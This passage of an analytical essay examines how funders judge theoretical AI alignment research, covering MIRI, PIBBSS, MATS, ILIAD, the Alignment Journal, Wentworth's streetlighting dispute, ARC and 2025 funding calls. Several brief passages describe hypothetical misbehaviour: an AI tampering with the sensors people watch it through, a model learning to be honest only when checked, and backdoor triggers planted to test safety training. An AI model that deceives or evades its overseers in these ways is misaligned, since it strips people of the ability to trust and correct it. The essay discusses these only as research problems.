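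Demski also said that MIRI had done some of its work in secret, and that this had left him feeling burned out. There was always an idea that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but it was unclear to him what. He thought secrecy also slowed the research by depriving researchers of feedback. If Demski is right, part of MIRI's programme had no clear theory of change even for the people working on it, a weakness that outside reviewers could hardly have seen.

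His position had improved by January 2026. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) he reported that grants and donations had covered his research for 2025 and 2026, and he asked on Manifund for money for 2027. He had led a project for four newcomers at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms teams around a researcher's proposal. Two of them co-wrote one of his papers. He was also about to take on scholars through MATS.

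Demski placed most of his hope for the theory in recent work on concepts by Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat's programme, half of it to go through MIRI. A year after parting with its theorists, MIRI was again receiving money for one theorist's work. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were both recommenders in the round's Main Track, which supplied part of the money. The fund published only the track's combined figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether either of them supported Eisenstat.

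Less is public about Garrabrant's later work. Organisers listed him as a speaker at the first conference of ILIAD, a project for mathematical alignment research, two months after the team left MIRI.

Other small groups have begun to train new theorists. Dovetail (2026), Alex Altair's agent foundations group, used a grant from the British government's research agency ARIA to offer ten-week fellowships in graduate-level mathematics to people living in the UK. AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, ran a seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty fellows, with Demski and Ngo among the mentors. It then asked donors on Manifund to pay its organisers the minimum wage for two months so they could prepare another. Nobody in these newer arrangements seems to have as much security as MIRI's theorists, who had salaries and permanent colleagues.

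### Whether other funders should follow MIRI

Some people concluded from MIRI's decision that agent foundations was not worth funding at all. They pointed out that MIRI had plenty of money, had funded AI safety research before anyone else, and knew this kind of theory better than most. They saw little reason for a less experienced funder to disagree with its decision to spend its reserves on other things.

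One defender of theory agreed that the research MIRI had been funding probably wouldn't yield much, but had more hope for several other lines of work. One was singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how systems such as neural networks learn when many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Another was Wentworth's hypothesis that different minds arrive at the same natural abstractions. A third was computational mechanics, which studies what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. As far as the defender knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had paid attention only to natural abstractions out of these.

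The defender was right that MIRI's judgment covered only its own programme. MIRI's leaders had not reviewed these theories and rejected them, so their decision to stop paying one team is poor evidence about research that team was not doing. Their argument about time is harder to answer, because it applies to any theory that would take decades to become useful. Singular learning theory is the least vulnerable to this argument, since researchers can try it out on existing neural networks.

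MIRI's verdict deserves more weight on the older agenda. Critics could dismiss Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016 as machine-learning researchers who favored their own field, but Soares and Yudkowsky had spent years on the theory and had good reason to want it to succeed. Their pessimism still depended partly on how soon they expected dangerous AI and how they wanted to use a pause in AI development. A funder who disagrees with them about either has less reason to copy their decision.

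### PIBBSS and MATS

Theorists without an employer need someone else to vouch for their work, and fellowships now do much of this. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits academics from fields other than computer science and helps them apply their skills to AI safety. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, but its fellowship keeps the old name.

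Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund and explained why in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). He thought some of the research it supports is unlikely to succeed but could be critical if alignment is harder than he expects or there is more time than he expects. Companies and programmes such as MATS already covered the more likely cases. He also credited PIBBSS with bringing in people like Adam Shai, who applies computational mechanics to the inner workings of AI models.

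Kidd noted that large AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations and from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He gave no figures, but he was well placed to notice such a shift. Because of it, he thought $25,000 was still meaningful to an organisation with a large budget. He donated only the minimum the project had asked for, so that other donors would have time to consider it.

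He also admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, whom he expected to find at PIBBSS. One of his reservations was that he had not examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants. His grant is therefore evidence that he trusted the people at PIBBSS, but very weak evidence for the theories they support.

PIBBSS's staff answered him in the comments. Board members, former fellows, mentors and others who know the organisation well read the fellowship applications and give the best candidates a trial task, such as writing a research proposal. Mentors make the final choice after interviews. For its few affiliate positions, PIBBSS looks for excellent past research and relies partly on word of mouth. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, wrote that these choices depend on his and his colleagues' own taste more than the fellowship choices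 do.

Teixeira generally preferred research that gets quick feedback from existing AI systems, but he thought MIRI's withdrawal was a reason for PIBBSS to also host some research without it. Another commenter doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended on similar feedback, and asked if PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira said it would have, and that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not learned from the industrial advances of their time.

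Kidd also worried that PIBBSS might give up its unusual ideas for mainstream interpretability. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, had the opposite concern. She was not entirely happy with its research output in the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because the researchers developing them had no contact with real systems, and so no way to judge what to work on next or whether they were making progress. She wanted PIBBSS to keep supporting ambitious theory, but to help researchers turn it into testable predictions and to give roughly 10–15% of its places to people who do experiments. Ammann's criticism is more persuasive than most complaints about theory because she likes theory and had watched these projects closely.

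MATS leaves even more of the choice to mentors. Kidd wrote that it selects scholars to fit the preferences of established mentors rather than for their original ideas. A mathematician who wants to study tiling agents can apply to Demski, but one whose theory interests no mentor has little chance. Kidd described the research MATS supports as about half basic and half applied, but he counted interpretability and AI model evaluation as basic along with agent foundations, so theorists may be a small part of that half. He also thought it takes 12 to 24 months to develop people who can connect theory with experiments, whereas MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension.

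PIBBSS later gained a much larger supporter in the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $1,014,000 for it in its 2025 round, compared with $289,000 for MATS. The Freedom Track accounted for $1,002,000 of PIBBSS's total and the Main Track for only $12,000. All but $20,000 of the total was a matching pledge, which PIBBSS could collect only by raising money from other donors.

### ILIAD

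ILIAD gives theorists an audience and a place to publish. About 120 people attended its first conference, in Berkeley in August and September 2024. Tickets were free, and participants could propose and run their own sessions. The way Wentworth later praised the conference started an argument about who deserves status in the field.

ILIAD (2025) acknowledged that the first issue of its proceedings, which contained nine papers, took more than eight months to appear. The organisers had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so authors often had to judge work outside their expertise. For the second issue, they offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not the reviewer liked the paper.

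The editors accept a subject if they think that it is worth studying and that no other venue could review it substantially better. They would rather give a worthwhile paper an imperfect review than none. This suits agent foundations, which has few other venues, but it makes acceptance a weaker sign of quality than it would be in a field with plenty of referees.

### The Alignment Journal

ILIAD's organisers had hoped their proceedings would lead to a proper journal, and in September 2026 the Alignment Journal announced its editors. A board of eight senior editors has the final say over what it publishes. They include Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI, and Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory. Others, such as Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, come from mainstream machine learning. Christiano is one of seven advisers, who do not normally handle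 papers.

A paper has to be correct, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at the time. Its main claim must also be significant without depending on any particular AI model, dataset or benchmark. The editors will reject most papers that only report a new benchmark or describe what was found inside a model. They welcome impossibility proofs, and failed attempts at a theory if the paper can explain the failure. These rules favour theorists as much as many machine-learning conferences favour experimenters. The requirement that a paper be valuable to read is the closest the rules come to requiring practical use, but a paper can meet it by helping other theorists.

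The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers. In an earlier plan, it proposed paying $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished in three weeks, would earn $600. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper. They compared this with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical American research paper.

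Each published paper comes with a summary by one of its reviewers. ILIAD tried this first, and Daniel Herrmann summarized a paper in which Demski tried to prove when an agent that follows a certain decision theory will choose not to rewrite itself. Herrmann explained that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers who expect new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He thought the paper's more significant contribution might be its definition of a fair decision problem, which could help philosophers compare decision theories that are now hard to test against each other. A funder could learn much more from this summary than from knowing only that a journal had accepted the paper. Rejected papers get no summary, however, so funders will not see what reviewers found wrong with the weakest work.

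One purpose of the journal is to make the best alignment research easier for funders to recognise, but it is not fully independent of them or of the other organisations that theorists depend on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many of these theorists, also helped pay for the journal. Principles of Intelligence is the parent organisation of the PIBBSS fellowship, ILIAD and the journal, although there are plans to make the journal independent. A theorist's fellowship, conference talk and publication could therefore all come from one organisation's projects, and a funder who counted them as three separate endorsements would overestimate the evidence.

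By October 2026 the Alignment Journal was open to submissions from anyone. Its website listed four papers under review, which so far had three of the nine reviewers they needed in total.

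## The dispute over whether status follows easy problems

John Wentworth, the theorist known for the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks the AI safety community rewards the wrong research. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay on LessWrong, he argued that most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", which means working on problems because they are easy to make progress on. The term comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. If Wentworth is right, funders who go by a researcher's standing will mostly pay for easy work and overlook the theory he thinks is necessary.

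### How easy problems could take over a field

Wentworth's main explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. It has four steps:

1. A researcher who picks an easy problem soon has results to show, and one who picks a hard problem usually has none.
2. Funders can see results, but they can hardly measure how much a piece of work improves humanity's chances of survival.
3. People with results therefore keep going and keep their funding, while the others give up or lose it.
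4. Over time, easy problems fill the field, whether or not solving them would help.

He gives the example of two invented graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems, produces some small but tangible results, and continues. The field keeps Bob, even though Alice understands her problem better than he understands his.

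Wentworth says that AI companies add another pressure. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker says that alignment is incompatible with racing, while another's views can be stretched just enough to allow racing. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, and his company ends up following an even more convenient version of them.

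Several readers described the same pressure from experience. One researcher wrote that they would have stopped chasing papers sooner if short grants had not required visible progress. A defender of MATS agreed that some scholars should have a year or two without having to apply for a new grant every six months. Another reader pointed out that people rarely write up their failures, so newcomers mostly hear about problems where somebody has succeeded.

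Wentworth's argument doesn't show that popular research is useless. He acknowledges that the easy problems could also be the right ones, but he assumes they mostly are not and refers readers to earlier essays for the reasons. His four steps explain how a field could keep working on the wrong problems, but a field working on the right ones would look much the same.

Alice may also have been wrong to give up. One commenter objected that nobody has proved that ELK or debate cannot work, and that researchers sometimes stop at the first apparent obstacle. Another noted that theorists disagree about which problems are hard. Christiano, for example, published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. The same commenter guessed that persisting with a doomed approach had been as big a problem as streetlighting, and mentioned the many leading agendas of 2018 that have made little progress. A funder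 therefore can't correct the bias just by rewarding people for choosing hard problems.

Wentworth's own career suggests that the pressure has limits, since the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both paid him for theory with no demonstrated use. However, he had also published a great deal, which is the kind of visible output he argues funders reward.

### Flinching from hard problems

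Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because even newcomers tend to drift towards easy problems. His third invented researcher, Carol, also works on ELK. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to watch it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. Her usual methods all depend on noticing mistakes and correcting them. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds goes back to something easier.

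Carol justifies working on the easier problem after she has chosen it. She may say that it is a useful step, or that it will help to align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about her reasons at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. A funder could reduce the selection effect by supporting Alice for longer, but more time would not help Carol if she keeps avoiding the harder problem.

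One reader asked whether this really happens. In their experience, the community rewards people for presenting new difficulties, so Carol could have gained respect by writing about sensor tampering. Another commenter was certain it happens, and recalled people openly saying five years earlier that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends. A third, who had met 100 to 200 people in the field over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work.

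The first reader agreed that people sometimes choose problems because they are easy to make progress on, but thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem. The reader argued that if those researchers' agendas were hopeless, Wentworth should be able to convince them of it, and was fairly sure he couldn't. Wentworth answered that people usually accept the flaw he points out, then say their work is still valuable as one part of a larger solution. He thinks producing a useful part is much harder than they assume, because they don't know what the other parts will look like.

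The flinching explanation is hard to test because Wentworth can treat a researcher's defence of their work as another rationalisation, and the commenters' impressions of their colleagues contradict each other. The selection argument is better because it concerns things outsiders could check, such as who stays in the field and who gets a second grant.

The reader's point about rewards is persuasive for LessWrong, where Wentworth's essay, which is entirely about difficulties, received more than 300 points. But votes provide no income, and a researcher can be admired for explaining why a problem is hard and still have nothing to put in a grant report. Wentworth's claim is therefore more plausible for money and jobs than for esteem on the forum.

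### Whom to recruit, and whether to keep them apart

Wentworth blames much of the problem on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs. He thinks these clubs mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who don't have the skills to work out how to approach the hard problems. He would rather recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, like many of those he had in mind from the first ILIAD conference. The degree itself doesn't matter to him, and he has only an undergraduate degree. He has tried training people instead, but concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

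A commenter with figures from MATS replied that only about 20% of its scholars in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. About half of those it accepted were working professionals, and fewer applicants came through student groups than through personal recommendations, social media posts or online courses. Wentworth was therefore wrong about at least one of the main routes into the field.

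Another commenter doubted that a physics postdoc's skills were the important ones, and thought a willingness to stay confused for years mattered more. Wentworth replied that he valued physicists mostly for how much applied mathematics they know. He wrote that people usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and borrowing its tools.

Wentworth also wanted the new recruits to form a mostly separate community, so that they would encourage each other's progress on hard problems. In the comments, a physics PhD student who wanted to help could see no way in except MATS, and feared ending up with streetlight research there. One person advised the student to start from first principles with other physicists, and warned that MATS would use up the student's energy and create social pressure to do conventional work. Others recommended MATS for the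 mentors and criticism it offered, and said the student could always change direction afterwards.

Separation can protect an unpopular idea until it has had a fair trial, but it also protects bad ideas. MIRI had already tried something similar. Vanessa Kosoy, who was grateful for MIRI's past support and thought it had made solid contributions, commented on the essay that MIRI had been something of an echo chamber and had not engaged enough with earlier research. She also suggested that theory's standing is low partly because many people assumed, when MIRI declared defeat, that any similar approach was doomed. If she is right, theory lost support partly because its best-known advocate gave up on it, which has little to do with how easy the alternatives were.

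### Whether partial progress counts

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared Wentworth to the linguists and computer-vision researchers who said neural networks learned surface patterns and made no progress on real understanding. Their criticism was reasonable, since the models often failed at simple reasoning, but the networks turned out to be a very big step forward, and more direct approaches to general intelligence did no better. Gao concluded that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like work on its hardest part.

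He added that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contribute nothing to general AI, but that the field still advances alarmingly fast. So bad research and bad incentives don't rule out good alignment research.

Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work also spreads most successfully. He partly accepted Gao's point about indirect progress, but argued that a partial solution is valuable only if it would still be relevant after the rest of the alignment problem is solved, because solving the rest will probably change AI systems in ways nobody can predict. He thought most work on making current methods safe would fail this test.

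Gao replied that for a long time the most admired work on AI capabilities had also been the wrong work. Researchers looked down on making models bigger because it wasn't novel. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early large language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how models improve with size.

Gao's history shows that researchers can admire the wrong work for years and their field can still succeed. It also supports Wentworth's view that status is a poor guide to value, but not his preference for theory, because the underrated work was crude and practical. But the people who built language models could measure whether each one predicted text better than the last. Nobody has a comparable measure for controlling machines much smarter than people, so alignment researchers may take longer to discover that they have been admiring the wrong work.

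The two men agreed about interpretability. Wentworth thought 90% of the research was bad, but its culture was much closer to what he wanted. He wrote that the field might plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as the world seems to have. Gao then listed four other areas he considered promising, including research on how neural networks generalise and on how to supervise AI systems at tasks people struggle to check. Wentworth called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning AI much smarter than humans. He later made an exception for singular learning theory, which is partly a theory of how networks generalise.

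### Theory and experiment as allies

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise the ILIAD conference, was flattered by Wentworth's praise but unhappy to see the event drawn into what he called an alignment culture war. He was excited about sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, and he thought research on debate was vital. He thought frightening demonstrations of AI behaviour might not be deep science, but he expected them to influence policy far more than a long theoretical essay would. He also believed that any well-grounded theory of deep learning would depend on mainstream experiments.

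Gietelink Oldenziel still thought that theory was neglected and might be crucial. He accepted that it could come too late, or fail while more ordinary methods succeeded, and that if it succeeded, it would do so by engaging with ordinary systems. He also worried that contempt for other researchers would make theory harder to defend. Theorists depend on funders and reviewers who mostly admire experimental work, so such contempt could cost them funding.

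He was less gentle in a comment under the essay, where he rewrote Wentworth's story about the chief executive. In his version, a researcher named John needs a post-mortem on the field, perhaps to excuse his own programme's lack of empirical grounding. John could engage carefully with other people's research, but he chooses to dismiss it provocatively because that doesn't require him to understand it.

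Gietelink Oldenziel also passed on a comment from Adam Shai, a computational mechanics researcher who disagrees with much of the mainstream but thinks people like him have to prove their point or do the work better themselves. Shai thinks it is easy to fool yourself with beautiful ideas, and he values experiments partly because they protect against this.

Some replies defended Wentworth. One agreed that mainstream research was valuable but thought an extra person could do more good working on theory, because so few people do. Another compared studying minds through the low-level parts of a neural network to learning arithmetic by examining a calculator's transistors. Someone answered that to understand why children resemble their parents, biologists had to study both genes and visible features, such as noses, and connect the two.

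Another commenter shared many of the theorists' worries but complained that they repeated the same general objection without going through the details of the research they rejected. This commenter had seen researchers change direction after a detailed conversation about how their work might fail. Wentworth replied that he did not expect this to produce useful research. He writes mainly for people who already sense that something is wrong with the popular approaches. If the commenter's experience is typical, it counts against the flinching explanation, because people who reflexively avoid hard problems should not respond so well to hearing about them.

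### Aschenbrenner's complaint and the Alignment Research Center

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who went on to work on alignment at OpenAI, complained that too many alignment researchers were doing abstract theory. He cited an estimate of 300 alignment researchers worldwide, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. Like Wentworth, he thought hardly any alignment researchers were working on the core difficulty, which he described as supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check. But he expected the solution to come from experiments on real models, and was very sceptical of MIRI's decision theory.

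One of Aschenbrenner's main examples was Christiano, whom he called the most respected alignment researcher in most circles. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021, and was working there on "heuristic arguments", mathematical explanations of a neural network's behaviour that are less strict than proofs. Aschenbrenner doubted that this would help, because almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks.

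Christiano's position in 2023 doesn't fit a simple version of Wentworth's argument, since he was the field's most admired member while doing difficult mathematics with no practical results. But he had earned much of his reputation earlier, by leading OpenAI's alignment team and proposing influential ideas such as iterated amplification, in which people use an AI's help to train a more capable one. Unlike Alice, an established researcher can take the risk of working on something unlikely to succeed.

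The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has changed its approach since then. Its theory team paused hiring in January 2024. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman reported that theoretical progress was faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He credited most of this to a more specific goal, which was to learn more about a network's outputs than one could by running it on random inputs.

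Random testing is a poor way to find rare disasters. Suppose a machine flips 20 fair coins and fails only if all of them land heads, which happens about once in a million runs. Someone who runs it 10,000 times has about a 99% chance of never seeing it fail, but anyone who knows how it works can calculate the exact risk by multiplying one half by itself 20 times. ARC wants to do something similar for neural networks, whose workings are far more complicated. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton presented ARC's "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that one can use a network's structure to estimate anything that random sampling can estimate, at least as well.

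*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains how the Alignment Research Center's work might make AI safer. Developers would estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably low. They would need an estimate that the model could not fool and a precise mathematical definition of a good outcome, even if that definition was too slow to compute in practice. ARC's research therefore has a clearer theory of change than most agent foundations research, but that theory depends on several things that nobody has yet built.

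Much of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) recent work concerns simple, untrained networks with random weights. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for such networks. Organisers can score an entry without judging the theory behind it, so the contest provides a clear signal of quality that agent foundations research lacks. A good score still wouldn't show that the method works on a trained model.

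Christiano returned in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he called the agenda "an ambitious bet" and said he expected ARC to grow rapidly over the next few months. ARC is also attracting the kind of person Wentworth wanted. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes one collaborator, Mike Winer, as a physics postdoc.

Aschenbrenner was partly right. ARC made faster progress once it had a goal that Neyman considered more concrete and closer to useful applications than its earlier ones. But ARC reached that goal by continuing with the mathematics, and it is too early to say whether the theory will work on the models people use.

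### Counting researchers by agenda

The best available figures come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025. For many agendas, it estimates the number of full-time researchers and names some funders. It does not total the funding, so readers cannot use it to compare how much money each agenda receives.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers | Funders named |
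|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (training models to give better outputs) | over 500 | Most of the industry |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 | None |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | "Everyone, roughly" |
| Learning dynamics, including singular learning theory | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's agenda) | 1–10 | None |
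| Natural abstractions (Wentworth's agenda) | 1–10 | None |
| Tiling agents (Demski's agenda) | 1–10 | None |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy's) | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
| Agent foundations | No estimate | None |

Wentworth is clearly right that few people work on theory. The review estimates how many people work on each of eight theoretical agendas, four of them in the table, and the estimates total between 14 and 73. Even the higher figure is about a seventh of the number working on iterative alignment. The true total could be lower, because one person can appear under several agendas, or higher, because the review has no estimate for agent foundations.

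The estimates are rough, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. Arb also admits that the review mostly captures work that people can already write papers about, so it probably undercounts the researchers Wentworth thinks the field overlooks. Research areas with no listed funder may still have funding. The review names no funder for natural abstractions or agent foundations, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants for both Wentworth and Sam Eisenstat in 2025.

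The number of people working on an agenda does not measure its status. AI companies need models that follow instructions, so they would employ hundreds of people on iterative alignment even if nobody admired the work. Christiano's agenda had very few researchers when Aschenbrenner called him the most respected person in the field. Interpretability also counts against Wentworth's argument, because it is one of the largest areas in the review and one of the few he thinks might be heading in the right direction.

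Even perfect counts for a single year could not show why the numbers are what they are. Easy problems might have driven out hard ones, as Wentworth says, or companies might have hired more experimenters. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to follow a group of newcomers for several years and see whether those who chose hard problems were more likely to leave or lose their funding. MATS and the funds that make small grants could probably start with their own records.

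## Two calls for proposals in 2025 and the theory they asked for

An open call for proposals is good evidence of what a funder wants to reward, because the funder has to say in advance which problems people should work on. In 2025, Open Philanthropy and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, each ran a large call that included theory. Both were willing to fund mathematics that nobody had yet used to make an AI safer, but they strongly preferred some kinds to others.

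### Open Philanthropy's stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024, according to an estimate in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article from Transformer, a news site that Open Philanthropy mainly funds. The two figures may cover different kinds of work, but the call was probably a big increase in spending.

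Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and anyone could start an application by sending in a 300-word summary. Manifund notes that the funder mostly finds projects through its own research rather than through applications, so the call gave theorists unknown to its staff a rare chance to get their attention.

Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas. It starred its eight favourites, put a dagger on three to show that it would set a high bar for them, and left ten unmarked. Most of the starred areas involved experiments on language models, such as planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model and testing whether safety training removes it. Open Philanthropy admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and said it was not a ranking of what mattered most.

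Theory was the main focus of two areas in Open Philanthropy's call and a large part of two others. The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes what applicants in each of these areas needed to offer.

| Area | Mark | What Open Philanthropy wanted | Contact with real AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Star | The probability of outcomes too rare for random testing to find | Ideally, tests on cases where brute-force sampling can check the estimate |
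| Theoretical study of inductive biases | None | Theories of why neural networks generalise well or badly | Required |
| Conceptual clarity about risks, including the nature of agency | Dagger | Clearer thinking about what could go wrong and which research would help | Preferred for work on agency |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | Entirely new research agendas | Some opportunity for feedback required |

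The starred area is the problem the Alignment Research Center works on, and Open Philanthropy recommended it particularly to people with strong theoretical backgrounds. Its great advantage is that a reviewer can check the answers. If a theorist estimates that a small model fails once in 10,000 runs, someone can run it ten million times and see whether it fails about 1,000 times.

Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about the theory of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network to learn one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. It thought experiments, where possible, were the more sensible way to learn about present models. It still wanted some theory, because no experiment can try every input and because people may have reason to distrust what future AIs say. Applicants had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic cases, and had to check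 that real networks do not commonly violate their claims. "Logical Induction", the paper that helped MIRI win $3.75 million from the same funder in 2017, would probably not have qualified.

### The reasons for the high bar

Open Philanthropy placed agent foundations under conceptual clarity. It said it might support research on how to identify an agent, which superintelligent minds would remain stable when they reflect on themselves, and whether an AI's goals are distinct from its beliefs. It wanted people with a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects and hoped they would connect their ideas to experiments, for instance by testing a definition of agency in a simulated world where agents emerge without anyone designing them.

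Open Philanthropy discouraged most applicants because the topic had exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and because its own staff "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". It used almost the same words about new, more transparent designs for language models, so theory was not the only area where it discouraged applicants.

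If research on agency is intractable, no funder should spend much on it. But if Open Philanthropy's staff simply can't judge it, Open Philanthropy could hire someone who can, or leave this research to a funder with better judges. Its admitted lack of expertise also weakens its claim about tractability, since people who can't recognise a useful proposal may not recognise progress either. Open Philanthropy did have some basis for its pessimism, because it had reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 and then funded MIRI's work for several more years.

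The high bar is a little surprising given why Open Philanthropy wanted the research. It feared that many present safety techniques would fail once AI could outsmart people, and thought a lasting solution seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory". It conceded in a footnote to the original version, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), that such research often takes years or decades to become usable, but thought there might still be enough time. MIRI's leaders had parted with their theorists a year earlier because they doubted there was enough time.

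Open Philanthropy could consistently want fundamental theory and discourage research on agency if theories of neural networks are enough. Betting that they are is reasonable, because nearly all advanced AI systems are neural networks and theorists can test their ideas on them. The bet would turn out badly if the dangerous properties of a very capable agent depend little on how its developers built it, which is roughly what agent foundations researchers suspect.

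Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a separate list of the call's grants, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any daggered proposal was funded. It has supported some theory of this kind, including Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, but that money may not have come through the call.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic and Microsoft also backed the project, so AI companies were paying for part of the research into making their own systems safe.

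More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. They shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in thirteen. The average award was roughly £450,000.

Shortlisted applicants worked with a UK AISI researcher for four weeks to improve their budgets, plans and theory of change. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The researcher could give a mathematician who knew little about alignment some help explaining why a theorem might matter. MIRI's outside reviewers in 2016 had no occasion to give such help.

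UK AISI arranged its questions by academic discipline to attract people from other fields. The disciplines in *Our priority research areas* run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and include information theory, learning theory, game theory and cognitive science. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrates. It also admitted that many of its questions were about debate and other ways to supervise AI at tasks people struggle to judge, and it invited proposals on problems it had not listed.

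Independent teams could apply too, but the terms suited universities better. UK AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, once grantees had reported on agreed milestones, and allowed payment in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a salary until the money arrives, but someone working alone may not be able to. Milestones are also difficult for theorists, who can hardly promise to prove a theorem by a set date.

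The programme may also have been too short to build a field. UK AISI had promised a second round for summer 2026, but it later wrote in *The Alignment Project*, an overview for applicants, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. An economist who tries alignment research on one grant may well go back to ordinary economics without a second.

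### What learning theory could do for a developer

Training data determine what a model should do only on the examples they contain. Suppose a learner sees that the answer for 0 is 0, for 1 is 1 and for 2 is 2. The rules "answer x" and "answer x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)" both fit these examples, because the extra term is zero each time. For 3, the first rule gives 3 and the second gives 9. The data don't favour either rule, so which one the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias.

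With a language model, the competing rules might be "be honest" and "be honest when somebody may be checking". If somebody may be checking throughout training, a model could learn either rule and get the same score. Developers would see the difference only after they had released the model.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks how developers' choices, including the training algorithm, the network's design, and the data and its order, affect which rule a model learns. The practical benefit would be the ability to steer training while it is under way. If developers could forecast that a run was about to produce a scheming model, they could change course before the model harmed anyone and before they had spent the rest of the training budget.

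One suggestion from singular learning theory is to track a network's local learning coefficient during training and see whether it changes before the model becomes less honest. The coefficient measures how complex the network's current solution is, and it is low when many small changes to the network's parameters would hardly affect its performance. Researchers could make a forecast before checking the outcome, a kind of test that the 2014 agenda never offered. A model that behaves well whenever researchers measure its honesty would still be hard to catch.

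Agent foundations also appears in this agenda, in the last of eight subsections on learning theory. UK AISI objects that AIXI and other standard models of ideal agents assume unlimited computing power, perfectly observed rewards or a clean boundary between the agent and the world. It wants a mathematical language for agents that have limited computing power, are part of the world and can be changed by it. This is close to the first topic on MIRI's 2014 list. The suggested reading includes work by Kosoy and Garrabrant.

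UK AISI's agenda also takes up one of Kosoy's problems, how to learn safely when some mistakes are irreversible. For example, a machine might have two unlabelled buttons. Pressing one makes the machine pay £1 a day forever, and pressing the other destroys it. A learner that presses a button at random has a 50% chance of never getting the money, and one that presses neither is certain not to get it. Whatever the learner does, it gets on average at least 50p a day less than someone who knows the right button, and having more time doesn't reduce that daily shortfall.

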